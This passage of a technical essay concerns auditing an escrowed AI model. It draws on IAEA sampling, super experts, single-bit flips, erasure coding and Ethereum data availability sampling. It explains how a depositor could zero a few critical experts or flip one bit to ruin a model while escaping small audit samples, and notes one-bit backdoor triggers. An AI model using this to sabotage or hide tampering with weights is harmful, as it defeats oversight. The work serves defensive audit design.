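Nuclear inspectors also have to decide how much cheating a sample should be able to catch. A state declares how much plutonium or uranium it keeps in each container, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measures some of the containers. The agency starts from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

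The inspectors divide this goal amount by the average content of a container and round up. The result, D, is the smallest number of containers a state would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity. They then choose a sample of

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)),

where β is the probability of missing the diversion that they are willing to accept. This is the approximation from above, solved for n.

The IAEA's technical manual (1982) gives an example of 360 containers of mixed-oxide powder, a nuclear fuel material, each holding 0.375 kg of plutonium. About 21 containers together hold 8 kg, and if a 5% chance of missing all of them is accepted, the sample size is 48.

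Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the IAEA's formula gives a sample at most three items larger than necessary in every case relevant to safeguards. They recommend the exact calculation where samples are expensive, as they are in an escrow. With 100 bad shards, the formula gives a sample of 296 shards for a 95% chance of detection, but 294 are enough.

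The agency often accepts a detection probability much lower than 95%. Its usual targets are 20%, 50% and 90%, and it combines sampling with seals, cameras and a running balance of the material. If only one of the escrow's 10,000 shards were bad, even the 20% target would require opening 2,000 of them.

A state can also remove a little material from many containers, hoping that inspectors will mistake the difference for measurement error. The IAEA therefore separates the probability of selecting a defective item from the probability of identifying it as defective. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, describes how to combine many crude measurements with fewer, more sensitive ones. In the 1982 manual, finding 75 emptied containers among 12,000 takes a sample of 470. If the state takes only a fifth of the contents of each container,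 it has to tamper with 375 to get the same total, so 96 precise measurements are enough.

A depositor that alters shards does better to concentrate the changes in a few of them than to spread them out. A hash comparison detects one altered bit as reliably as a shard full of junk, so each extra altered shard raises d, the number of bad shards, and with it the chance of detection. This holds only for shards that differ from the commitment. If the depositor committed to the wrong contents from the start, such as last year's model, the hashes match and auditors have to judge the contents by other means. They may then recognise only some of the false shards. If they recognise half, the 99% chance of catching at least one of 100 bad shards falls to about 90%.

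The IAEA also divides material into groups of similar items, called strata, and samples each as if the whole goal amount might be missing from it. The 1982 manual shows that a state then gains nothing by taking a little from each group, because its chances of escaping detection in each group multiply, and the overall miss probability stays at or below the planned 5%. The manual also models sampling as a game in which the state picks the items to falsify and the inspectors pick the samples. This gives almost the same sample sizes, for example 479 instead of 470.

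If the parties knew which shards were most important, the auditors could divide the shards into strata and sample each separately. Suppose one error in any of 100 critical shards would ruin the model, while the other 9,900 could tolerate up to 99 bad ones. For 95% detection, the auditors would open 95 critical shards and about 290 others, or about 385 instead of the 9,500 needed without strata. However, they would see nearly all of the critical part of the model.

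### A significant quantity of weights

The equivalent of a significant quantity would be the smallest amount of false data that makes the deposit useless, or so much worse than the reference model that the states relying on the deposit would have rejected it. This figure is harder to set than the one for plutonium, and the parties would have to agree on it before choosing a sample size.

Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, explain that the agency's plans treat all items in a stratum as holding the same mass. One kilogram of plutonium is about as important as another, but shards can all be 100 MB and still differ greatly in importance. Liu and Tsai cite research in which a few targeted changes to the weights were enough for an attack. A state that diverts plutonium needs the material itself and has to remove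 kilograms of it, whereas a depositor already has the weights and can spoil only as many shards as the cheat requires.

The parties could roughly estimate how many accidentally damaged shards a model can tolerate by taking an open model of similar design, replacing randomly chosen shards with junk, and recording how many it takes to make the answers noticeably worse. This would tell them little about a depositor who picks the shards deliberately, who might need to corrupt only one. Redundant coding could raise the number for missing and unreadable shards. But unless the number is well above 10 shards out of 10,000, the auditors will have to read about a quarter of the model to have a 95% chance of detecting the damage.

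## When a handful of altered shards is enough to ruin the model

In several open models, almost everything else depends on a few places in the weights. A depositor who spoils only those places may need to alter just one to ten shards, which a modest sample could miss. Random damage usually has to affect many shards to do harm, because large language models can lose a substantial share of their weights with little effect, so a modest sample will usually catch it.

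### Super experts

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, tested how much a mixture-of-experts model depends on particular experts. They measured the model's scores while skipping a few "super experts", which they suspected were critical, whenever the router chose them. For comparison, they skipped the same number of experts picked at random, first from the whole model and then only from the layers that contain the super experts.

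Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 6,144 experts, three of which are super experts. Skipping those three lowered its average score over nine tests from 70.2 to 55.0. Its score on school mathematics fell most, from 89.6 to 42.4, while its score on a test of everyday physical common sense fell only from 79.3 to 72.5. Skipping three random experts barely changed the average, which was 70.4 when they came from the whole model and 70.2 when they came from the same layers as the super experts.

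The harm was much greater when the model reasoned at length before answering. In that mode, Qwen3's average over five harder tests fell from 69.4 to 4.0. DeepSeek-R1, another open reasoning model, dropped from 75.6 to 1.8 when it lost 10 of its 15,677 experts, but stayed at 75.5 when it lost 10 chosen at random. On nearly every problem in one mathematics test, the damaged model repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

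Su and colleagues also explain that so few experts can do this because the super experts sit in early layers and give the first token of a text extremely large internal values. Later layers use that token as an "attention sink", which absorbs attention not needed elsewhere. Without the super experts, the sink in Qwen3 lost around 90% of its attention in layer after layer, and that attention spread over the rest of the text. The fault therefore affects every later step of the calculation, including layers whose own weights are intact.

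Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, found the same three super experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They took eight versions of the model, seven of them adapted to label abusive online comments, and removed the least-used half of the experts, more than 3,000, from each. Six versions still worked, although each had lost one or two super experts. The other two gave no readable answers. One had lost two super experts and the other all three. When the team kept all three and removed other experts instead, both versions worked again. Removing the least-used experts also works badly in the smaller DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, trace this to a single super expert.

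Some models depend less on their super experts. Aleksandrov and colleagues found two in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but the model could still label comments without them, possibly because its designers gave it a built-in substitute for the attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes newer designs that weaken or suppress the sink, such as Qwen3-Next and LongCat-Flash, so these may also depend less on super experts. Outsiders cannot tell whether a secret frontier model depends heavily on its super experts.

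### Three bad shards in an audit

Suppose that each expert fills one shard. For Qwen3-30B-A3B this is a realistic size, since an expert has about 5 million weights, or 10 MB at two bytes per weight. A dishonest depositor replaces the super experts with zeros and leaves everything else alone. This does the same damage as skipping them, because an expert made of zeros adds nothing to its layer's output. The formula for the detection probability then gives the following results, ignoring the small part of each model that lies outside the experts:

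| Model | Super experts | Average score with and without them | Caught by a 1% sample | Disclosed share for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 and 1.8 | 10% | 26% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 and 55.0 | 3% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3 and 43.9 | 2% | 78% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 and 49.4 | 1% | 95% |

The scores come from Su and colleagues, who tested all four models.

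To have a 95% chance of catching the depositor, auditors would have to open about 3,900 of Qwen3's shards or 4,100 of DeepSeek-R1's. Developers of secret models are unlikely to accept that. Three shards altered at random would be just as hard to find, but they would hardly affect the model. A small sample is therefore least reliable against people who know the model well, and that always includes the depositor.

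The percentages for slightly altered experts, as opposed to zeros, apply only if someone has tied the Merkle root to the reference model.

Smaller shards help somewhat, but only if the depositor has to spoil a whole expert. If the depositor cut each of Qwen3's experts into ten shards and zeroed all three super experts, a 1% sample would catch at least one of the 30 bad shards 26% of the time.

### One weight or one bit

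Some models depend heavily on single weights. Yu and colleagues first described these "super weights". Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated their experiment on ten models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They set between one and six weights to zero and measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 10 tokens.

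Five of the ten models collapsed:

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before and after | Accuracy on school science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 and 47,951 | 60.6% and 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 and 42,024 | 73.3% and 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 and 3,543 | 81.9% and 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 and too large to compute | 80.3% and 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 and too large to compute | 80.8% and 25.1% |

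Random guessing gets about 25% of these questions right, so changing just one of Mistral-7B's roughly seven billion weights left it doing no better than chance on this test.

The other five models, among them Gemma-2-9B and three later versions of Llama, showed no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon does not apply to all language models. That conclusion may be too strong, because they chose the weights in these five models by a different method, which may have missed any super weights the models have.

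Changing a single bit can be enough to ruin a model. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, tested seven open models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The models answered 53–77% of the questions correctly before the change, and every one scored zero after it. Since guessing would give 25%, they had presumably stopped producing valid answers. These scores come from the most damaging of three attempts on 100 questions, so they are close to a worst case. Still, each model had between 8 and 53 bits that could individually push its score below the level of guessing, and the search covered only a small number of candidates. The changed weight also stayed within the normal range for its layer, so auditors who looked only for implausible numbers would miss it.

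Some models are much more fragile than others. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) ran 320 trials on each of three models, changing one bit at a time. Perplexity rose above 1,000 in 69 trials on Llama-2-7B and 58 on Mistral-7B, but in only 3 on Gemma-2-2B. They suggest that Gemma may be sturdier because it relies less on extreme internal values, but they did not test this.

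Random errors are far less dangerous. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) ran 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small, older model, changing a different random set of about three bits in every 10,000 each time. Perplexity rose above 100 in 26 trials and stayed close to normal in most of the others. A memory fault during the depositor's preparations would therefore probably do little harm, although the affected shard would no longer match its hash.

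Liu and Chen also propose a defence that mixes the weights of each layer without changing the layer's result, spreading its dependence on extreme values more evenly. In the eight models they tested, reproducing a given one-bit failure then took thousands of changed bits. This helps against faulty memory and attackers who can change only a few bits. It would do little for an escrow, because the thousands of changes could all fit into one 10 MB shard, which contains 80 million bits. The depositor would also be the one applying the defence.

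A single altered weight corrupts only one shard, and an audit that samples 460 of 10,000 shards would miss it more than 95% of the time.

### What a test run would notice

Damage on this scale is hard to hide from anyone who can run the model. DeepSeek-R1 normally solves 97.6% of the problems in one mathematics test, but only 4% without its super experts. If auditors tested the escrowed model on five of these problems, a damaged copy would fail all five about 82% of the time. An intact copy would do so about once in 125 million runs, assuming its mistakes are independent. Some of the flipped bits that Wang and colleagues tested made one output, such as a blank line, dominate the answers to different questions. That kind of damage is even easier to spot.

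Multiple-choice tests, however, can miss serious damage because the model only has to pick one of a few given answers. When OLMo-7B lost two weights, its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, but it still answered 60.5% of the science questions correctly. Ali and colleagues removed a quarter of the experts from three models and replaced each one with its average output. The models kept 92–97% of their multiple-choice accuracy but only 5–65% of their score in school mathematics and at most 17% in programming. Auditors should therefore ask the model for long calculations and working code.

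A narrow test can even make a damaged model look better. Before any adaptation, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 0.47 out of 1 at labelling abusive comments. After Aleksandrov and colleagues removed half its experts, including two of the three super experts, it scored 0.58. Auditors who used only this task might have concluded that the deposit was in excellent condition. Comparing many kinds of answers with those of the live service would be safer.

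In a sealed facility that can run the model, the auditors no longer depend on a sample to find altered shards, so the test run mainly protects against a depositor who committed to weights that were already damaged. If the parties cannot agree on a facility, the auditors have only the sample, with its 3% chance of catching three bad shards.

Neither a small sample nor a short test run would reveal subtle planted behaviour, such as a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave on certain inputs. Liu and Chen cite work in which changing a single bit was enough to plant such a trigger.

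### Repairing a damaged model

The states that rely on the deposit might be able to repair it, since in an emergency they would have the whole model in readable form and probably other capable models to help. Fan, He and colleagues tried something similar in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights.

Researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with random noise whose spread was 200 times that of the matrix's normal values. The copy's accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 58.5% to zero. They then gave the damaged copy to the undamaged model and told it only that some values were corrupt. The undamaged model could read the copy's weights, write programs to change them and run the copy up to 20 times, but it could not train the copy.

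The model first identified the earliest layers as the likely source of the damage and tried several changes, which proved useless or harmful in its tests. It then compared the largest weight in each matrix with the median. In the damaged matrix, the largest was 1,397 times the median, a far higher ratio than in any other. The model capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55.0%. The repair also helped on tasks that weren't used to develop it. On six tests with images, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, which is 83% of the undamaged model's accuracy.

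This is impressive for a fairly small open model, but repairing an escrowed model would be harder. The repairer was the undamaged model, which the states would not have. Smaller models in the same family failed: the one with 2 billion weights made no change, and those with 4 and 9 billion left their damaged copies at zero. The damage was also crude, since values hundreds of times too large are easy to find and can be capped. A missing super expert leaves nothing to cap, and the bits that Guo and colleagues changed left no extreme values.

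Once the key holders have released all the keys, anyone with a correct Merkle root can hash every shard and see which ones do not match, but the hashes do not help to reconstruct the original weights. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes the same limitation in a repair tool. With a clean copy of the model, the tool can trace a fault to single bits and restore them. Without one, it can only identify the faulty block and reduce that block's influence. That may help when the block produces extreme values, but probably not when it has lost something that the rest of the model needs.

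More training might make up for the loss. Aleksandrov and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3 to label comments, and removing all its super experts lowered its score only from 0.807 to 0.803. But that training had also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 7 to 275. A replacement shard from an earlier deposit might work better if both versions came from the same base model, because Su and colleagues found that later training does not change which experts are the super experts. But nobody seems to have tried this.

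The possibility of repair is a reason to keep a damaged deposit, and repairs should become more likely to succeed as models get better at this kind of work. But that possibility is a weak reason to accept a smaller sample, because the states would learn whether the repair works only after they had lost access to the original.

### Opening critical shards more often

If a few shards matter much more than the rest, auditors can open them more often. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they could open the shards that hold the three super experts at every audit. This would disclose 0.05% of the experts and would certainly expose a depositor who had spoiled any of the three. A random sample would have to disclose 63% of the experts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the three.

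Game theory offers a way to set the rates when shards differ in importance. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources decides how often to check each place, and an opponent who knows these rates, but not the actual draw, decides where to cheat. Let p_i be the chance that the auditors open shard i, and h_i the harm if that shard is bad and they miss it. A depositor who spoils one shard and fears no penalty will choose the one with the highest expected harm,

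(1 − p_i) · h_i.

The auditors want to make this maximum as small as possible. They should therefore take openings away from harmless shards and give them to harmful ones until the expected harm has the same value v for every shard that they sample at all. This gives

p_i = 1 − v/h_i,

and they should never open a shard whose h_i is less than v. The auditors find v by adding up all the rates and setting the total equal to the number of shards they can afford to open.

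For example, suppose a bad shard does 100 units of harm if it is one of 100 critical shards and one unit if it is one of the other 9,900. If the auditors spread 460 openings evenly, each shard has a 4.6% chance of being opened, and a depositor who spoils a critical one causes 95.4 units of expected harm. The best rates are 99% for each critical shard and 3.6% for each ordinary one. The auditors still open 460 shards on average, but the depositor can now cause at most 0.96 units of expected harm.

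The draw needs only a small change. A program hashes the public random seed with each shard's number, converts the hash to a value between 0 and 1, and selects the shard if that value is below the shard's sampling rate. The sample size then varies a little, usually between about 420 and 500 shards in this example. The auditors can publish the rates in advance because the calculation already assumes the depositor knows them.

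A penalty reduces the number of openings further. If the depositor gains h_i from an undetected bad shard and loses L when caught, cheating does not pay as long as

p_i ≥ h_i / (h_i + L).

With L = 1,000, the auditors need a 9.1% chance of opening each critical shard but only a 0.1% chance for each ordinary one. That comes to about 19 openings per audit, compared with 909 if they had to use the same rate for every shard. This works only if the penalty can deter the depositor.

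The disclosed share of the model doesn't show how many critical shards the auditors see. In the example without a penalty, they see 4.6% of the model, the same share as in an even sample, but that includes nearly all of the critical shards. With the penalty, they see about nine critical shards in each audit, and after ten audits they have seen around 61 of the 100. Opening the same critical shard again discloses nothing new unless the developer has deposited a new version. Whether the developer would mind depends on what these shards reveal, which may have little to do with how much altering them would damage the model.

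The auditors also have to know which shards are critical. The developer can measure this, but a dishonest developer would leave the shard it had spoiled off the list of critical shards. Auditors can't use results from other models instead, because super experts are in different places in different models. A secure enclave that already holds the live model could run the measurements and sign the list, but both sides would have more software to check. The list might then stay accurate for some time, because Aleksandrov and colleagues found the same three super experts in a later release of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

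Mistakes in the list would not do much harm. In the example without a penalty, a critical shard that the auditors wrongly consider ordinary has a 3.6% chance of being sampled, rather than 4.6%. The greater worry is that single critical weights may be too numerous or too hard to find for any list to be complete. The list also needs protection, because anyone who wanted to make the deposit useless could use it to choose which few shards to destroy.

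## Redundant coding against missing and unreadable shards

A depositor can protect the file against a few missing or unreadable shards by applying an erasure code before the audit begins. The deposit then holds more shards than the file needs, and any large enough subset restores the rest. To make the file unrecoverable, a cheater would have to spoil so many shards that even a small sample would probably include one.

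### Spare pieces

Suppose a file consists of two numbers, 5 and 9, and the depositor also stores their sum, 14. If the 9 goes missing, subtracting 5 from 14 recovers it. A cheat must therefore destroy two of the three pieces to make the file unrecoverable, and an auditor who opens one piece at random catches this two times out of three. Without the sum, the cheat would need to destroy only one of two pieces, and the auditor would catch it half the time.

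*Coded Merkle Tree* (Yu, Sahraei and colleagues, 2019) gives a larger example with four data pieces and four sums, each of two neighbouring pieces. To make one data piece unrecoverable, a cheat has to remove three of the eight pieces: the data piece and both sums that contain it. Opening two pieces at random then has a 64% chance of revealing a missing piece, compared with 50% when one of four pieces is missing and there are no sums.

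A Reed–Solomon code gives more protection for the same storage. Any four of its eight pieces restore the file, so a cheat has to remove five to make it unrecoverable, and two openings catch this 89% of the time. The code uses the same mathematics as Shamir's key sharing. In a small example, the data pieces 10 and 2 are the heights of a line at x = 1 and x = 2, with all arithmetic modulo 11. This is the earlier line y = 7 + 3x, and its heights at x = 3 and x = 4 are 5 and 8. The depositor stores all four heights. Any two determine the line, so 5 and 8 are enough to recover 10 and 2. With k data pieces, the polynomial has degree at most k − 1.

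Unlike key sharing, a Reed–Solomon code adds no randomness, and its first k pieces are the data itself, so the coded shards still need encryption.

### From 10,000 shards to 20,000

To encode the escrowed model, a program takes the first two bytes of each of the 10,000 shards, treats them as values of a polynomial at 10,000 points, and computes its values at 10,000 more. These become the first two bytes of 10,000 extension shards. The program does this for each successive pair of bytes in the shards, 50 million times in all. It uses a finite field with 65,536 elements, one for each two-byte pattern, so there are no rounding errors. The depositor then encrypts each of the 20,000 shards under a separate key and builds the hash tree over all of them. The tree gains one level, and the deposit grows from 1 TB to 2 TB.

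Any 10,000 of the 20,000 shards restore the file. A shard with false content counts as missing, because it fails its hash check and the program leaves it out. *Robust Remote Data Checking* (Curtmola, Khan and Burns, 2008) relies on the same step in cloud storage. The hash checks double the number of false shards the code can tolerate. Without them, the program would have to work out which shards were wrong, and could correct at most 5,000.

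To make the file unrecoverable, a cheat must spoil at least 10,001 shards. Each random opening then has about a 50% chance of hitting a bad shard, so the chance that ten openings all miss is less than 1 in 1,000. If the auditors initially put the chance that the file is unrecoverable at 10%, ten clean openings lower it to about 0.01%. Those openings show them 1 GB of plaintext, or 0.1% of the model's volume. Roughly half of that comes from extension shards, which contain mixtures of weights from across the model rather than readable weights.

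Less redundancy also helps, though the auditors then have to open more shards:

| Shards stored | Extra storage | Shards a cheat must spoil | Openings for 99.9% detection | Volume disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (no coding) | none | 1 | 9,990 | 99.9% |
| 11,000 | 10% | 1,001 | 73 | 0.7% |
| 12,500 | 25% | 2,501 | 31 | 0.3% |
| 20,000 | 100% | 10,001 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 40,000 | 300% | 30,001 | 5 | 0.05% |

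Storage costs little compared with the value of keeping a frontier model secret, so doubling the deposit seems worthwhile. Keeping two plain copies of every shard also takes 2 TB but gives far weaker protection than redundant coding. A cheat could destroy the file by spoiling both copies of one shard, and ten openings would catch that only 0.1% of the time.

The depositor should encode the shards before encrypting them. If it encrypted the 10,000 original shards and then encoded the ciphertexts, the storage providers could repair lost files without keys. But a wrong key would still make its shard permanently unreadable, because the code would only restore a ciphertext that nobody could open. Wrong keys are the main reason to sample, since the keyless storage check already finds every missing or damaged ciphertext.

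### Proofs of retrievability

*PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) combined coding with spot checks to define a proof of retrievability, a test that shows a client can get a whole file back from an archive. Coding repairs the small losses that provable data possession may miss.

In their main scheme, the client applies an error-correcting code to the file, encrypts it, and hides random check blocks, called sentinels, among the encrypted blocks, where the archive cannot tell them apart. To check the file, the client requests some of the sentinels and compares them with the values it expects. If the archive has corrupted three random bits, the check will probably miss them, but the code repairs the damage. If it has corrupted 20% of the file, the code may fail, but each sentinel has about a one-in-five chance of exposing the damage, and the client can request hundreds. In a typical setup, the file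 grows by about 15%.

Juels and Kaliski found it impractical to code a large file as a whole, so they cut it into small groups of blocks and coded each group separately. An archive operator who knew which blocks belonged together could then destroy one group and leave everything else intact, so Juels and Kaliski also shuffled the blocks into a secret order.

A secret order would not help in an escrow, because the depositor does the coding and knows the groups. Suppose it coded the 10,000 shards in 100 groups of 100, each extended to 200. Spoiling 101 shards of one group would destroy part of the model, and opening ten shards would catch this only 5% of the time. The depositor should therefore use one code across all the shards. Curtmola and colleagues considered coding a whole file at once too slow in 2008, but an escrow has only 10,000 large shards. Even the textbook method takes about 5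 × 10^15 multiplications for 1 TB, which a small group of GPUs could probably finish within a day, and much faster methods exist.

Juels and Kaliski also acknowledge that an archive can pass every check and still refuse to return the file. In an escrow, key holders could likewise release ten keys for an audit and withhold the rest in an emergency. A code can make up for 10,000 missing keys but not 20,000.

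### How Ethereum uses sampling

Blockchains have a similar problem with blocks of transactions. Many users run light clients, programs that download only a short header for each block and rely on others to check the contents. A dishonest block producer could publish the header but withhold the few hundred bytes that contain an invalid transaction, so that nobody could prove the fraud. *Fraud and Data Availability Proofs* (Al-Bassam, Sonnino and Buterin, 2018) proposed data availability sampling as a remedy. The producer codes the block and publishes a Merkle root over the coded pieces. Each light client then asks for a few random pieces and accepts the block only if it receives them all.

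The blockchain Ethereum has used a version called PeerDAS since its Fusaka upgrade, which the Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka Mainnet Announcement* (2025) scheduled for 3 December 2025. PeerDAS applies to blobs, large packets of data that other networks post on Ethereum so that anyone can check their transactions. A Reed–Solomon code doubles the length of each blob, and the network divides the extended blobs into 128 columns. *EIP-7594* (Ryan, Feist and colleagues, 2024) specifies that any half of the columns is enough to recover all the data.

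An ordinary node receives 8 of the 128 columns, which is a sixteenth of the extended data and equal in size to an eighth of the original. In theory, this allows eight times as many blobs, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Priorities Update for 2026* (2026). Developers are raising the number gradually. Two adjustments, the second on 7 January 2026, increased the target from 6 to 14 blobs per block. More increases should come with the next upgrade, Glamsterdam. It had no date for the main network in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

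Sampling gives a single light client weaker evidence than it gives an escrow's auditors. A block producer can wait and release only the pieces that the first clients request, so sampling needs enough clients to collect together the pieces that restore the block. In an escrow, the root fixes the ciphertexts and keys before the draw, and the storage check confirms that all the ciphertexts are there. If the key holders also received their shares before the draw, ten openings by one group of auditors are enough.

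### Valid and invalid codewords

The figure of ten openings also depends on the 20,000 shards forming a valid codeword, which means that at every position a single polynomial of degree below 10,000 passes through all 20,000 values.

Suppose a depositor stores 5, 9 and 20 instead of 5, 9 and 14. Each piece opens properly and matches its hash, but if the 9 goes missing, the other two give 15 in its place. In an escrow, the depositor could fill all 10,000 extension shards with random bytes, commit to them and give the key holders the right keys for them, but a wrong key for one original shard. Only one of the 20,000 shards would fail to open, so opening ten shards would catch it 0.05% of the time, and nothing in the deposit could restore it. Yu and colleagues call this an incorrect-coding attack.

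Clients in Juels and Kaliski's scheme did not face this attack because they encoded their own files. Auditors cannot detect it from a small sample, because some polynomial of degree below 10,000 passes through any 10,000 values. They would have to open at least 10,001 shards to find a contradiction, and by then they would have the whole model.

Ethereum prevents the attack by replacing the hash tree with a commitment to the polynomial. Each piece comes with a short proof that its value lies on the committed polynomial, and a block producer cannot make such a proof for any other value. *A Documentation of Ethereum's PeerDAS* (Wagner and Zapico) proves the scheme secure under plausible assumptions and in an idealised model of what attackers can compute. Like Verkle trees, these commitments need a trusted setup and are vulnerable to quantum computers.

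Hall-Andersen, Simkin and Wagner, in *Foundations of Data Availability Sampling*, describe an alternative that needs only hashes. An escrow could adapt it like this:

1. The depositor publishes the Merkle root, and a hash of the root determines a long list of random multipliers.
2. The depositor multiplies the numbers in each shard by these multipliers and adds up the results, which reduces the shard to a single number. It publishes all 20,000 of these numbers.
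3. The auditors check that one polynomial of degree below 10,000 passes through them. This must be so if the coding is correct, because adding up multiples of such polynomials gives another one.
4. For each shard they open, the auditors repeat the calculation and compare the result with the published number.

A depositor that filled the extension shards with junk before it knew the multipliers would almost certainly fail one of the last two steps. A limited number of wrong shards could go undetected, but the code can correct up to 5,000 of them without knowing which they are. To be 99.9% sure that there are no more than that, the auditors would need about 24 clean openings, or 0.24% of the model's volume, instead of ten. The published numbers should be longer than two bytes to rule out chance matches. They also contain a little information about the weights, which the depositor would have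 to mask. Hall-Andersen and colleagues did not need to hide anything, since the data on a blockchain are public.

They also discuss a general-purpose cryptographic proof that the committed pieces form a codeword, but consider it far from practical in most cases. If a secure enclave already rebuilds the hash tree from the live model, it could do the coding as well.

### Fraud proofs after the fact

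In the scheme by Al-Bassam and colleagues, the block producer encodes the data without proving that the encoding is correct, and other nodes look for mistakes. A node that has collected enough pieces restores the data, re-encodes it and compares the result with the Merkle root. If they differ, the node sends the pieces and their hash paths to the light clients, which repeat the check and reject the block.

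With a plain Reed–Solomon code, such a fraud proof is as large as the original file. Al-Bassam and colleagues therefore arrange the data in a square and code every row and column separately, so that one faulty row or column is enough to prove fraud. An escrow could arrange its 10,000 shards in a 100 by 100 square and extend it to 200 by 200. A fraud proof would then need about 100 shards, or 10 GB instead of 1 TB. However, the deposit would grow to 4 TB, and a cheat could make part of the file unrecoverable by spoiling 10,201 of the 40,000 shards, or about a quarter. Auditors would need 24 openings to detect this with 99.9% probability. *PANDAS* (2025) describes a similar square for a future version of Ethereum, with 256 by 256 cells extended to 512 by 512. Yu and colleagues shrink the fraud proof further with a code made of small sums, where a single wrong sum, such as 5 + 9 = 20, proves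 fraud.

Fraud proofs work on a blockchain because many nodes can read the data within seconds. In an escrow, only the depositor can read enough shards to find a coding error until the key holders release the keys in an emergency. As Hall-Andersen and colleagues point out, the shards and a signed commitment would then be evidence that anyone could check, and the depositor could lose a bond. But the states would still lack a working model, so an escrow should establish at the start that the shards are coded correctly.

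### Recoverable and genuine content

A valid codeword guarantees only that the file can be recovered, not that it contains the weights of the reference model. Hall-Andersen and colleagues stress that data availability sampling ensures that some data are available but guarantees nothing about their contents.

Coding protects against shards being lost, damaged or encrypted under the wrong key after the coding step. It does not protect against a depositor who altered the weights beforehand, because the extension shards would be consistent with the altered weights and would restore them in an emergency.

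The benefit is much greater if outside evidence, such as an attestation by the live service, ties the coded root to the reference model. Any false shard then fails its hash check, and the code replaces it with the true one. A small sample of an uncoded deposit would probably miss three false super experts, but in this case they would do no harm. Ten openings would rule out, with 99.9% confidence, damage that the code could not repair.

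## What the decrypted shards give away

Auditors who open 460 of 10,000 shards read 46 GB of a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. If they open ten shards of a coded deposit, they read 1 GB. The developer has less to fear from the volume of data than from what it reveals about the model's design and how much it helps someone build a working copy.

### Volume, design and help towards a copy

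Auditors see more of the weights with every new shard, but they learn about the model's design almost at once. A single shard shows the number format. Its 50 million weights probably also contain enough repeating patterns to show the row length of a matrix, from which auditors can often work out the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it). If they also open the table of tensors, they learn the whole architecture in the first audit. They may also learn where the model came from, since Bin Adil and Aamir's fingerprinting tool needed only 100–300 MB to recognise a model's parent.

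Developers treat such facts as secrets. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) queried two older OpenAI models through the public interface and worked out the final layer of each, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. The attack cost less than $20 and revealed the models' widths, 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo. Width often indicates a model's total size, which OpenAI had stopped publishing. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. Opening a few shards would give auditors the same kind of information without any attack.

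Help towards a working copy is the hardest of the three to measure. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the computing needed to produce an equally good model with the leaked information by the computing needed to train the original. A ratio of 1 means the leak doesn't help, and a ratio near 0 means the thief practically has the model. The measure was devised for models that many strangers train together over the internet, each holding a few layers, but it suits an escrow equally well. The paper treats the architecture as public and protects only the weights, so a developer who agrees would worry little about the design facts.

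### How disclosure adds up over audits

If each audit draws a fresh random share s of the shards, the auditors will on average have seen

1 − (1 − s)^k

of them after k audits. The total grows a little more slowly than k times s because later samples repeat some of the earlier shards.

| Audits | 50 of 10,000 shards each time | 460 of 10,000 each time | 10 of 20,000 coded shards each time |
|---|---|---|---|
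| 1 | 0.5% | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 21% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 38% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 61% | 2.0% |

The last column gives the volume read as a percentage of the original file.

Auditors who pool their samples see as much of the model as a single auditor who drew all of them. Suppose three states each independently draw 460 shards once a year. After five years each has seen 21% of the model, but together they have seen 51%. The depositor can't tell whether they have pooled their samples, and allied governments routinely share secrets, so it should assume they have. The simplest solution is to give all three the same sample, chosen using a public beacon.

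Data markets have the same weakness. One buyer may use several identities, as Karapapas and colleagues note, or several buyers may collude, so that each inspects a different sample and none pays. In the network Long and colleagues describe, a participant could leave and rejoin under new names until it had held every layer. A limit on how much each auditor may see therefore does little unless it applies to all auditors together.

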